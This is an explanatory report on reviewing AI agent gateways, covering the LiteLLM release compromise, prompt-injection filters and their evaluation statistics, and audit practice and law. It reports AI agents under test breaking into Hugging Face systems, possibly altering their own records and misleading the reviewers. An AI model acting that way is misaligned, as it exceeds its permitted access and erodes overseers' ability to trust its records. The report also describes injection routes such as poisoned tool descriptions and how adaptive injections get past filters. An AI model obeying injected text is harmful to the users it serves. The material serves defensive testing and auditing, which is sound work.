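On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM first said that someone had entered an internal LiteLLM installation and taken GitHub tokens from its logs. Two days later, it replaced that explanation with *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. It left the earlier updates online with a warning that parts of them were wrong or incomplete. News articles from 22 October still contain the first explanation, so it helps to check the date of anything written about the attack.

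The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the final account. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM exposed the master key of an experimental platform for running agents by committing it to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. It had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it on 10 October.

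The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights, although a separate account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. Using this token, the attacker changed LiteLLM's build workflows to extract secrets and obtained two engineers' tokens.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that only the account on the office laptop could approve a release. Any engineer could then start a release and any other engineer could approve it, so that the team could ship fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Someone also deleted the workflow's records, which made the investigation harder.

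On the day of the attack, the company wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The final account suggests that the controls were not very independent, because the owner's token gave access to the workflows and led to the two engineers' tokens, which together satisfied the two-person rule. A reviewer can test for this by taking over a test account with an ordinary engineer's access, then one with an owner's, and trying to publish a harmless package to a test index from each. The engineer's account should never be able to publish alone. If the owner's account can, the attempt should at least alert someone else.

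On 30 October, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which addresses why the hardening after March did not prevent the second attack. The root-cause analysis already suggests much of the reason. The new pipeline had no permanent PyPI token to steal, so the attacker took over the accounts that controlled it. None of the March changes would have detected an unrevoked key on a platform that did not yet exist.

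Someone has to try using an exposed key to confirm that it fails, because a ticket marking it as revoked isn't proof. A reviewer can search a vendor's public repositories, including their history, for exposed credentials and ask the vendor to demonstrate that each one no longer works.

The malicious package went up on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but the package stayed up until about 13:20, and some Docker tags pointed to malicious images until 14:20. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, The Vanguard USA reports. The package ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM, and took provider credentials from the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

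### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Build provenance adds a record of the build system and the source code. When LiteLLM announced its new pipeline in the spring, it hoped that both would let users be confident that its releases were "safe and from us". They can help show that a release came from LiteLLM, but neither involves anyone judging whether the code is safe.

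In the March attack, the attackers used a publishing token and bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so a user who required proof that a package came from the pipeline would have refused both versions. In the October attack, the pipeline itself released the malware with a genuine signature, so a user who checked the signature correctly would still have installed it.

The build record was more informative. It listed the Docker image's source as "Berri-AI/litellm", according to the security firm Socket, whose analysis Help Net Security reports. The real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". The provenance was accurate, but it helped only people who compared the source's name with the one they expected. An automated check for an exact match would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook.

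| Check by the user | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| The package comes from LiteLLM's pipeline. | Fails | Passes |
| The build record names the official repository. | No valid record | Fails |
| The contents match the official source code. | Fails | Fails |
| The package has been public for three days. | Fails | Fails |

(The first two rows assume that the user had a way to make the check. LiteLLM did not yet sign its images in March.)

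Comparing each package with its source would have caught both attacks, since IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for 1.107.0 was clean. LiteLLM made this comparison by hand for its older releases in March. If it had run the comparison automatically before each release, on a system that the owner's token could not control, the October package would probably have failed the check. But the attacker had access to all of LiteLLM's repositories and could have put the malware in the official source code. The package would then have matched its source, and the build record would have named the right repository.

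A delay would have worked even then, provided somebody noticed the malware in time. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore packages less than a few days old, and PyPI and LiteLLM removed all three malicious versions within three hours. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took whatever version was newest, a habit that made both attacks so effective.

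LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing in November. With keyless signing, the build service receives a short-lived certificate for each build, so there is no stored key to steal. This is an improvement, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker never had to steal the signing key.

### What the audit covered

Veria Labs tested the LiteLLM proxy and reviewed improvements to the pipeline. LiteLLM does not appear to have published the scope of the work, the version examined, the number of days spent or a full report. In April it said the audit was continuing, and there is no public end date. With this information missing, outsiders can sort the problems only roughly.

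| Problem | Relation to the audit |
|---|---|
| Identity cache | Covered. Veria Labs found the flaw. |
| SQL injection in the key check | Probably covered. The flaw was in the proxy when the audit began, but a bounty hunter reported it. |
| Missing role check on the MCP preview | Probably covered. LiteLLM does not credit Veria Labs with finding it. |
| Host-header bypass | Unclear. The underlying flaw was in a library. |
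| Design of the new pipeline | Partly covered. Veria Labs reviewed the improvements, but its conclusions are not public. |
| Unrevoked key, owner's token, relaxed approval rule | Outside the audit as described. All three appeared after it began. |

The SQL injection is the clearest candidate for a flaw the audit missed. Like the identity cache, it was in the part of the gateway that decides who a caller is. But Veria Labs might have found it independently, or might not have reached that code yet. Confirming that the audit missed it would require knowing the audit's scope and the dates.

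An application audit cannot fairly be blamed for the October attack, because LiteLLM leaked the key two months after the testing, and the approval rule the testers might have reviewed in March was no longer in force on 21 October. But a buyer can reasonably ask whether anyone outside the company was responsible for another review when the rule changed. The company's compliance reports are no substitute for one. LiteLLM (2026) announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, when the master key had been public for more than three months.

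An audit of PyPI shows that a published scope can include release infrastructure. Trail of Bits' *Our audit of PyPI* (2023) names two codebases, the website that handles packages and the system that deploys it. It also lists the areas the auditors concentrated on, so a reader can tell whether a flaw found later was in an area they examined. The auditors afterwards checked the repairs. Trail of Bits has since worked on LiteLLM. The company announced this on 23 November, and according to the announcement's title, the fixes are still on the way.

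## Testing a gateway's filters against injected instructions

A single test would have been enough to confirm or rule out most of the flaws in LiteLLM's gateway. If an ordinary user can change the configuration even once, the role check is missing. If the gateway refuses the attempt, it will keep refusing the same attempt until someone changes the software or its settings. A filter for injected instructions, however, classifies text, often with a language model, and misclassifies some of it. Passing one test is therefore much weaker evidence for a filter than for a role check, though threat catalogues list prompt injection alongside missing checks and leaked keys.

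A filter can miss an injection or block harmless work by mistake. A reviewer has to estimate how often each happens, because a filter that blocks everything would miss no injections but would also stop all harmless work.

### What mcp-context-protector checks

mcp-context-protector is a small program that combines exact controls with an optional statistical filter. It sits between an AI application and an MCP server and inspects the messages that pass between them. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced the beta version in July 2025. The firm designed it largely to stop what it calls line jumping. A model reads the descriptions of its tools before it calls any of them, so a malicious description can influence the model even if the agent never uses that tool.

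When a user connects a new server, mcp-context-protector blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the application. The user reads the server's instructions and tool descriptions on the command line and decides whether to approve them. The program saves the approved version and compares later ones with it, a method called pinning. If a tool's description or parameters change, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. This would stop the issue tracker whose new description asks for a customer's earlier emails.

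According to its documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* checks for changes to a server's instructions, its tool descriptions and the format of each tool's inputs. It does this when it connects to the server and whenever the server sends a notification that its tools have changed. A malicious server might not send that notification, so a reviewer should change a tool description during a connection without sending one and check that the new text never reaches the agent.

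The program keeps its approvals in a file in the user's home directory and treats any configuration there as approved. An agent that can edit files on the same machine might therefore be able to approve a server on its own. A reviewer can test this by trying to change the file with the agent's permissions. The attempt should fail.

Pinning cannot cover tool replies, because they differ from call to call. The user can instead choose a guardrail that scans each reply for injections. If the guardrail flags a reply, the program quarantines it and sends the application an error message. The user can then read the reply and release it if the alarm was false. The program scans replies only if the user names a guardrail when starting the program, so a reviewer should check the installed settings first.

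| Control | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Block a new server until a person approves it | Exact | Connect an unapproved server. No description should reach the agent, and every call should fail. |
| Block a tool whose description has changed | Exact | Change one word. The tool should disappear until someone approves it. |
| Make hidden terminal control characters visible | Exact | Send each such character and compare the output. |
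| Keep a flagged reply in quarantine | Exact | Ask for the reply before anyone has released it. The request should fail. |
| Recognise an injection in a reply | Statistical | Send many injected and many harmless replies, and count both kinds of mistake. |

The exact controls still depend on a person's judgement. Pinning can guarantee that the model sees only approved descriptions, but whoever approved them may have overlooked something. Trail of Bits warns that users will suffer alert fatigue if servers change often, and recommends that security engineers review such changes centrally. Pinning also doesn't prevent a server from changing what a tool does while keeping its description the same.

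mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a short comment on the release, objects that developers would have to set up MCP through the wrapper instead of the environment they already use. It also argues that chaining gateways is impractical, so developers would prefer one general gateway with security features. That seems right for most companies, and it is a good reason to look for pinning in the agent gateway itself.

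### One filter in two evaluations

mcp-context-protector supports LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source collection of guardrails. One of these, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that looks for the explicit wording of an attack in a piece of text. Another, AlignmentCheck, has a larger model read the agent's whole history and look for departures from the user's goal. mcp-context-protector cannot use AlignmentCheck because it does not see the whole conversation. A gateway that carries only tool calls would have the same problem.

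In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested both guardrails on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks for agents that use tools. They ran the guardrails over published recordings of ten models doing the tasks, with and without an injection in a tool's output. Attacks succeeded in 17.6% of cases without a guardrail, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 and 1.75% with both.

False alarms reduced the share of completed tasks from 47.7% to 47.0% with PromptGuard 2 alone and to 42.7% with both PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck. PromptGuard 2 therefore wrongly stopped about 1.5% of the tasks that the agents would have completed, and the two together stopped about 10.6%. For a user of mcp-context-protector, the relevant attack success rate is 7.5%, because the lower rate requires AlignmentCheck.

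The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and it used only one type of injection. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) independently tested PromptGuard 2 and nine other defences. They wrote 60 longer tasks and combined them with injections to make 560 test cases. The data agents read in these tasks also contains helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so a filter can't score well just by removing everything that looks like an instruction.

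| | *LlamaFirewall*, ten models | *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a filter | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Attack success with PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, no filter | 47.7% | 53.3% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, PromptGuard 2 | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack, no filter | Not reported | 55.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack, PromptGuard 2 | Not reported | 20.8% |

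PromptGuard 2 cut successful attacks by 57% in Meta's evaluation and by 28% in the independent one. The two evaluations used different models and tasks, so the gap does not prove that Meta's figure was too favourable. Meta also reports that the classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreak prompts in a private English test, while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. A vendor could truthfully quote 57%, 28% or 97.5%, so a buyer should ask which test a percentage comes from.

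The rise from 53.3% to 60.0% is only four tasks out of 60 and is probably due to chance. The fall under attack is much larger. When PromptGuard 2 detected an injection, the test set-up discarded the tool's entire output, including the information the agent needed. A quarantine like the one in mcp-context-protector would let a person recover that information, but the agent would have to wait.

Another filter, ProtectAI, reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 0.85%. But with ProtectAI running, the agent completed none of the 60 tasks, even when there was no attack. A reviewer who measured only missed attacks would have considered ProtectAI one of the best defences in the evaluation.

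Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because newer ones have probably learned to resist this well-known type of injection. If so, reviewers may credit the filter with stopping attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded on a selection of older test cases, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% succeeded without a defence. Two filters each reduced this to 7.5%, but agents completed 40% of their tasks with one and 90% with the other. A reviewer should therefore use some new injections and run every test once without the filter.

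### What a run of clean results allows

Suppose a reviewer sends *n* injections and the filter stops them all. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean trials. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

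The rule helps interpret published tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. The result is impressive for a model, but it is still consistent with an attack success rate of about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a different test, in which an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Anyone who can email a support address can try 15 times, so reviewers should state whether the rate they report is per attempt or per attacker.

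A trial counts only if the injection reached the filter or the agent under test. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports an audit of a benchmark that counted 43 injections as trials, although 39 never reached the agent. If a reviewer saw no misses in such a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, because only four trials were valid.

The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required it. Shaw scored one set of recordings both ways and found that this mistake raised the measured attack success rate from 1.2% to 21.7%. Reviewers can avoid both errors by keeping, for each trial, the text that reached the agent, the filter's verdict, and every tool call with its arguments.

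False alarms need a similar check, because an agent can fail harmless tasks even without a filter. In Shaw's own tests, an agent with no defence failed 7.7% of the harmless tasks. When a second language model judged each tool call, the agent failed 11.5%. The increase was only two tasks out of 52, so it is weak evidence that the judge did harm. There is also no sign that the judge helped, since it did not stop the one attack that had succeeded without it.

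It is easier to run many trials than to make them independent. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) describes 169 attacks on an agent with live email, chat and web access, 150 of which combine ten templates with five goals and three channels. A filter that recognises a template once will probably recognise most of its other versions, so the 150 cases may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 26%.

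The bound also assumes that future injections will resemble the tested ones, which fails against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter that had stopped every fixed injection let 28% succeed once the injections were adapted to the defended agent.

The bound is more reliable for false alarms, because ordinary customers don't change their emails to trigger a filter. But even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 tool replies a day, of which ten contain an injection. A filter that flags 1% of harmless replies would quarantine about 100 of them daily, so at best one alarm in eleven would be real. Reviewers may soon start releasing quarantined replies without reading them.

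### What a report may claim about a filter

A report can state how many injections from a named set got past a specific version of the filter, with a given setting and model. It should also state how many harmless replies the filter held back, and give the results without the filter. If the trials were independent, it can add the upper bound on how often injections like those tested would get past the filter. It should not claim that the gateway prevents prompt injection. *MetaPI* (2026) found no existing defence that combined strong security with strong utility in realistic tests against attackers who adapt.

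An overall attack success rate can hide large differences between channels. In LivePI, attacks through group chats succeeded every time against all five models, partly because the agent's software presented other people's messages to the model as if its user had written them. Attacks through public tutorial pages never succeeded against four of the five. A company whose agent reads group chats would learn little from the overall rate, which ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model.

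The reviewer should report some checks of how the gateway uses its filter as pass or fail. A filter can scan only the text it receives, so the reviewer should check that the gateway never passes on part of a large reply unscanned, as agentgateway once did with large requests. The reviewer should also stop the filter and check whether the gateway fails open or closed.

### Permissions when the filter misses

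*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that filters are useful as one layer of defence but give no guarantee against attackers who adapt. Permissions can still limit the damage when a filter misses an injection. Suppose an injection in a customer's email gets past the filter and causes the support agent to try to open a ticket in a confidential project. The policy engine can refuse the call without recognising the injection, because this agent is never allowed to open tickets in that project.

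LivePI offers some evidence for this approach. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with fixed rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or held it for a person to approve. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate test of ordinary work, the rules held eight of 899 tool calls and blocked one. But the researchers had tailored the rules to the attacks in their test, so the result may not carry over to other attacks. They also did not measure the filter alone, so each layer's contribution is unknown.

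A reviewer can check the permissions by setting the filter to pass everything and repeating the matrix of authorisation tests. The gateway should still refuse every forbidden call. If one succeeds, the operator has been relying on the filter to enforce a permission and needs to tighten the permission rule rather than improve the filter.

An injection that uses only permitted calls can still get through, for example by having the agent copy a customer's details into a ticket that outsiders can read. If an agent reads outside email, the operator can reduce this risk by removing its tools for publishing or sending data, or by requiring a person to approve each use of them. Approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them.

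## Who reviews, with what access, and what the report may claim

Few buyers of an agent gateway can repeat a reviewer's tests, so they depend on someone else's report, usually written on terms the vendor agreed to. In 2026, an anonymous writer accused a compliance firm of inventing the evidence behind its clients' certifications. The same year, a team of researchers investigated a serious incident at OpenAI under tight limits, which they published in detail. The two cases help explain what makes a report credible.

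### The dispute over Delve

The start-up Delve automates the work of obtaining security certifications, including SOC 2 reports. In March 2026, DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they fully complied. According to DeepDelver, the supposedly American auditors were Indian "certification mills" that approved whatever they received.

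Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied this and called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain shared wording, because many companies have similar controls, but they would not explain identical test results for companies with different systems. It is therefore more useful to compare the test results than the wording.

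TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further evidence. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* covers Delve's exit from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Inc. names the AI start-up Lovable among the clients that were moving to rivals, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable denied being a customer. An investor or a customer may leave just to protect its own reputation, so such departures do not establish that any particular report was false.

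TechCrunch reports that LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications before the March attack. The attack is poor evidence for the allegations against Delve, because the attackers used a publishing token that a compromised scanner had leaked, and auditors preparing an honest SOC 2 report could also have missed that weakness.

While the dispute continues, a buyer can ask the accounting firm named on a SOC 2 report to confirm whether it issued the report and which period it examined. The buyer can also ask the vendor for the evidence behind one or two controls. For example, if the report describes how the vendor removes departing engineers' access, the vendor should have a dated record of a real case.

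### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of that investigation.

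| Term | What METR reports |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, under contract to METR |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August, of which the original plan covered two |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance, one of them at OpenAI's request |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
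| No access | The main model involved, and OpenAI's infrastructure except through requests for data |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. |

The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. They excluded the questions a customer would probably most want answered: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody can fairly cite METR's work as approval of the repairs.

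METR also disclosed the limits of its review. It could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing. There was so much material that the reviewers had AI agents read most of it, and those agents made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time. The reading agents also ran on one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

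One commenter on a public copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR was more positive, praising OpenAI for sharing more data on request and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI seems to have been generous with its data but could have stopped sharing it at any point. METR would like AI companies to log such incidents routinely and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

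### Who pays, and who can hold the report back

Vendors pay for many security reviews, and the resulting reports can still be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. A third party can also pay for the review, as CNCF did for Istio's second audit.

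A reviewer that refuses a fee can still feel pressure to be lenient. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting reviewers in future. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that these concerns affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. A firm that hopes for repeat business from a gateway vendor has a similar reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the current review.

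The vendor's power to suppress a report is probably a bigger problem than the fee it pays the reviewer. A vendor could commission three reviews and publish only the most flattering, and readers could not know about the other two. One remedy is for the reviewer to announce the scope and dates of a review before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if no report followed.

The vendor still needs a chance to correct errors and remove dangerous details. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A gateway reviewer should have the contractual right to make such a statement, or to disclose that the vendor did redact something important.

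### Access to the right records

METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler search for agents that had used their main communication channel. METR says the additional visits and data led it to expand and revise its report significantly. If it had stopped after the planned two days, the report would have listed the same names but been weaker.

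METR also tested how complete the larger set was. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

A gateway reviewer can use this method. For the support agent, the reviewer picks 100 tickets at random from the issue tracker's records and looks for the matching calls in the gateway's log. Missing calls mean that the log is incomplete or that some agents bypass the gateway to reach the tracker. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because a vendor that picks examples from its own logs can only supply calls that it logged.

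Anyone can read the code of an open-source gateway, so reviewers need privileged access mainly to see who can publish a release, which secrets the build system holds, and what is in the private records of earlier findings. For a penetration test, they also need the operator's actual settings. If the vendor refuses any of this, the report should say so next to the conclusion that the refusal weakens.

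### Competence for this particular job

An honest, independent firm can still lack the right skills. METR's team knew a great deal about how AI agents behave, which is different from knowing how a gateway should check a token or bind a session. A review of an agent gateway needs people who understand identity systems, web protocols and release pipelines, plus someone who can design a fair statistical test if the gateway has a filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of this expertise could subcontract or form a consortium.

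Certificates and a well-known name are indirect evidence of competence. Earlier public reports by the same reviewers are better evidence, especially if they list what the reviewers tried without success. A buyer can also ask a firm to test an old version of the gateway, with known flaws that have since been fixed, and see how many it finds. The firm could look up published flaws, so this test works better with flaws that the vendor found itself and never announced.

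### What to publish, and when

LiteLLM gives its customers some fixes early because it fears that attackers learn from public fixes. The same concern applies to an audit report that describes unfixed flaws.

One objection to delaying disclosure is that it protects only those who get the fix, while everyone else doesn't know they need to act. An attacker may also discover the flaw by comparing the package before and after the fix. A short delay with a fixed end date still seems defensible if the vendor uses the time to prepare a fix for everyone.

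The argument for delaying publication applies only to the details of unrepaired flaws. The vendor can immediately publish which version was examined, how many days the review took, who the reviewers were and which areas they did not reach, because this information gives an attacker little help. It can also publish the number and severity of unresolved findings, then describe each finding after repairing it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and a summarised or redacted version to outsiders. A gateway vendor could also give the full report to large customers under a confidentiality agreement.

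### What the rules of 2026 require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires companies to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The signed text is later and may differ in detail.

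A company that only makes gateway software trains no such model, so the duty does not apply to it. A large AI developer's own gateway might come up in an audit, because the developer has to manage the risk that a model it uses internally gets around the developer's oversight. Even then, the law addresses catastrophes, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

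The bill's rules for auditors are still a useful model for a gateway contract:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking.
- The report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.
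- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the enacted law has provisions on the auditor's independence, experience and access.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal safeguards and procedures that a company needs around an AI system or model to comply with California law. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required.

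The definition's final wording could cover some reviews of agent gateways. A gateway is a control for an AI system, so an outside audit of one might count if a company needs the gateway to comply with a California law. A review that a buyer commissions purely for its own assurance probably would not count. The definition is not limited to frontier developers.

Registered auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a material role in the audited subject within the past 12 months. Their reports must list any matters in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. That rule would have helped readers of several of the gateway audits, who cannot tell which tests the auditors ran. However, auditors don't have to give the report to anyone but the client. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting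 rules by following their own professional standards, so the registry may change little for firms that issue SOC 2 reports.

SB 813, California's other new law, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for these organisations' expertise and methods. An assessment might cover an agent gateway as part of a larger AI system, but the gateway's vendor is not required to seek one. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so it gives gateway buyers no legal right to an outside audit.

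More rules may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". For now, a buyer who wants an independent review of a gateway must arrange it by contract.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company can support. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, so they are not neutral about the value of such work. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

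| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the system from outside, plus some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
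| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The authors regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

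The AAL levels do not fit gateways well as a single scale. Trail of Bits reviewed Istio's ztunnel with full access to the source code, which is deeper access than AAL-1 offers, but spent only two engineer-weeks on it. Neither "limited" nor "high" would describe both the access and the length of that review, so a gateway report should state them separately. The costs of the levels are also out of proportion for a small open-source project.

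Other parts of the proposal would transfer more easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a sound component can belong to a badly run system. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key from an experimental platform, which a review of the gateway's code would not have covered.

They also want reviewers to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when any of them stops being true. For LiteLLM, reviewers could have written that their conclusion about the release pipeline held only while just one account, on the office laptop, could approve a release. When the company relaxed that rule in October, customers would have known that the conclusion had expired, if someone had been required to tell them about the change.

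## What a review of an agent gateway should cover

A reviewer can say when a conclusion stops being valid only if the scope states which property was tested. The published flaws suggest which properties to test. In many of them, the gateway checked something other than what it was supposed to protect. For example, agentgateway let a rule inspect only the beginning of a large request. In others, the gateway made no check at all, as with the LiteLLM endpoints that ignored the caller's role.

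Some flaws were visible in the design, and others only in the code or a running copy. The weakness behind LiteLLM's October release was in its accounts and approval rule. A review of the code alone would therefore miss some of the most damaging cases.

Anderson's three requirements still work as an outline for a review. Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor* reproduces them as an entry in a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. The entry leaves each organisation to fill in the access policies that the mechanism should enforce. For a gateway, that means writing down which agents may call which tools, and on whose behalf, before any testing starts.

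Some published recommendations cover parts of what a review should examine. *Sharpening the Blade* (2026), by Blueinfy, a firm that sells penetration tests, lists seven questions for assessing an MCP gateway, including whether someone can register a malicious server. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification of how the gateway in its agent toolkit should behave. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* (April 2026) is a draft of the chapter on agents in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements. In the tables below, the "Basis" column gives the source that recommends each property, or "Inferred" if the property follows from the flaws and audits. The tests are also inferred unless the text names a source for them.

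### Always invoked

| Area | Property | Test | Evidence in the report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network paths | Agents can reach tools and models only through the gateway. | Try every upstream directly from every place where agents or their tools run. | Starting points, destinations and results | Blueinfy |
| Protocol versions | A call gets the same decision in every supported version. | Send each test call in each version. | Results side by side | Inferred |
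| Translated requests | The upstream receives the call that the gateway authorised. | Record the call at the gateway, the policy engine and the upstream. | All three records | Inferred |
| Sessions | A session works only for its own user and upstream. | Try it as another user and on every other route. | Number of attempts and refusals | Inferred |
| Failures | The gateway refuses a call that it cannot check. | Stop, delay and break each component that takes part in a decision. | Each fault with its outcome | Microsoft |

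Blueinfy calls direct access to MCP servers one of the most overlooked deployment mistakes and describes how testers found it at one unnamed client. The client had connected Claude Cowork, an AI workspace for employees, to internal databases and MCP servers. The testers learned the addresses of backend services from redirects and error messages, then called the services directly. The calls succeeded without authentication because it had depended mainly on software in front of those services. Blueinfy has an interest in such stories, but the method is ordinary and would work the same way against services behind an agent gateway.

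The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not prevent an agent from bypassing the gateway and calling an upstream server directly. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the server may accept calls from anyone who can connect. If a server does use authorisation, MCP's *Security Considerations* says it must reject tokens meant for another recipient. A reviewer can test this by sending the agent's gateway token directly to the upstream server, which should refuse it.

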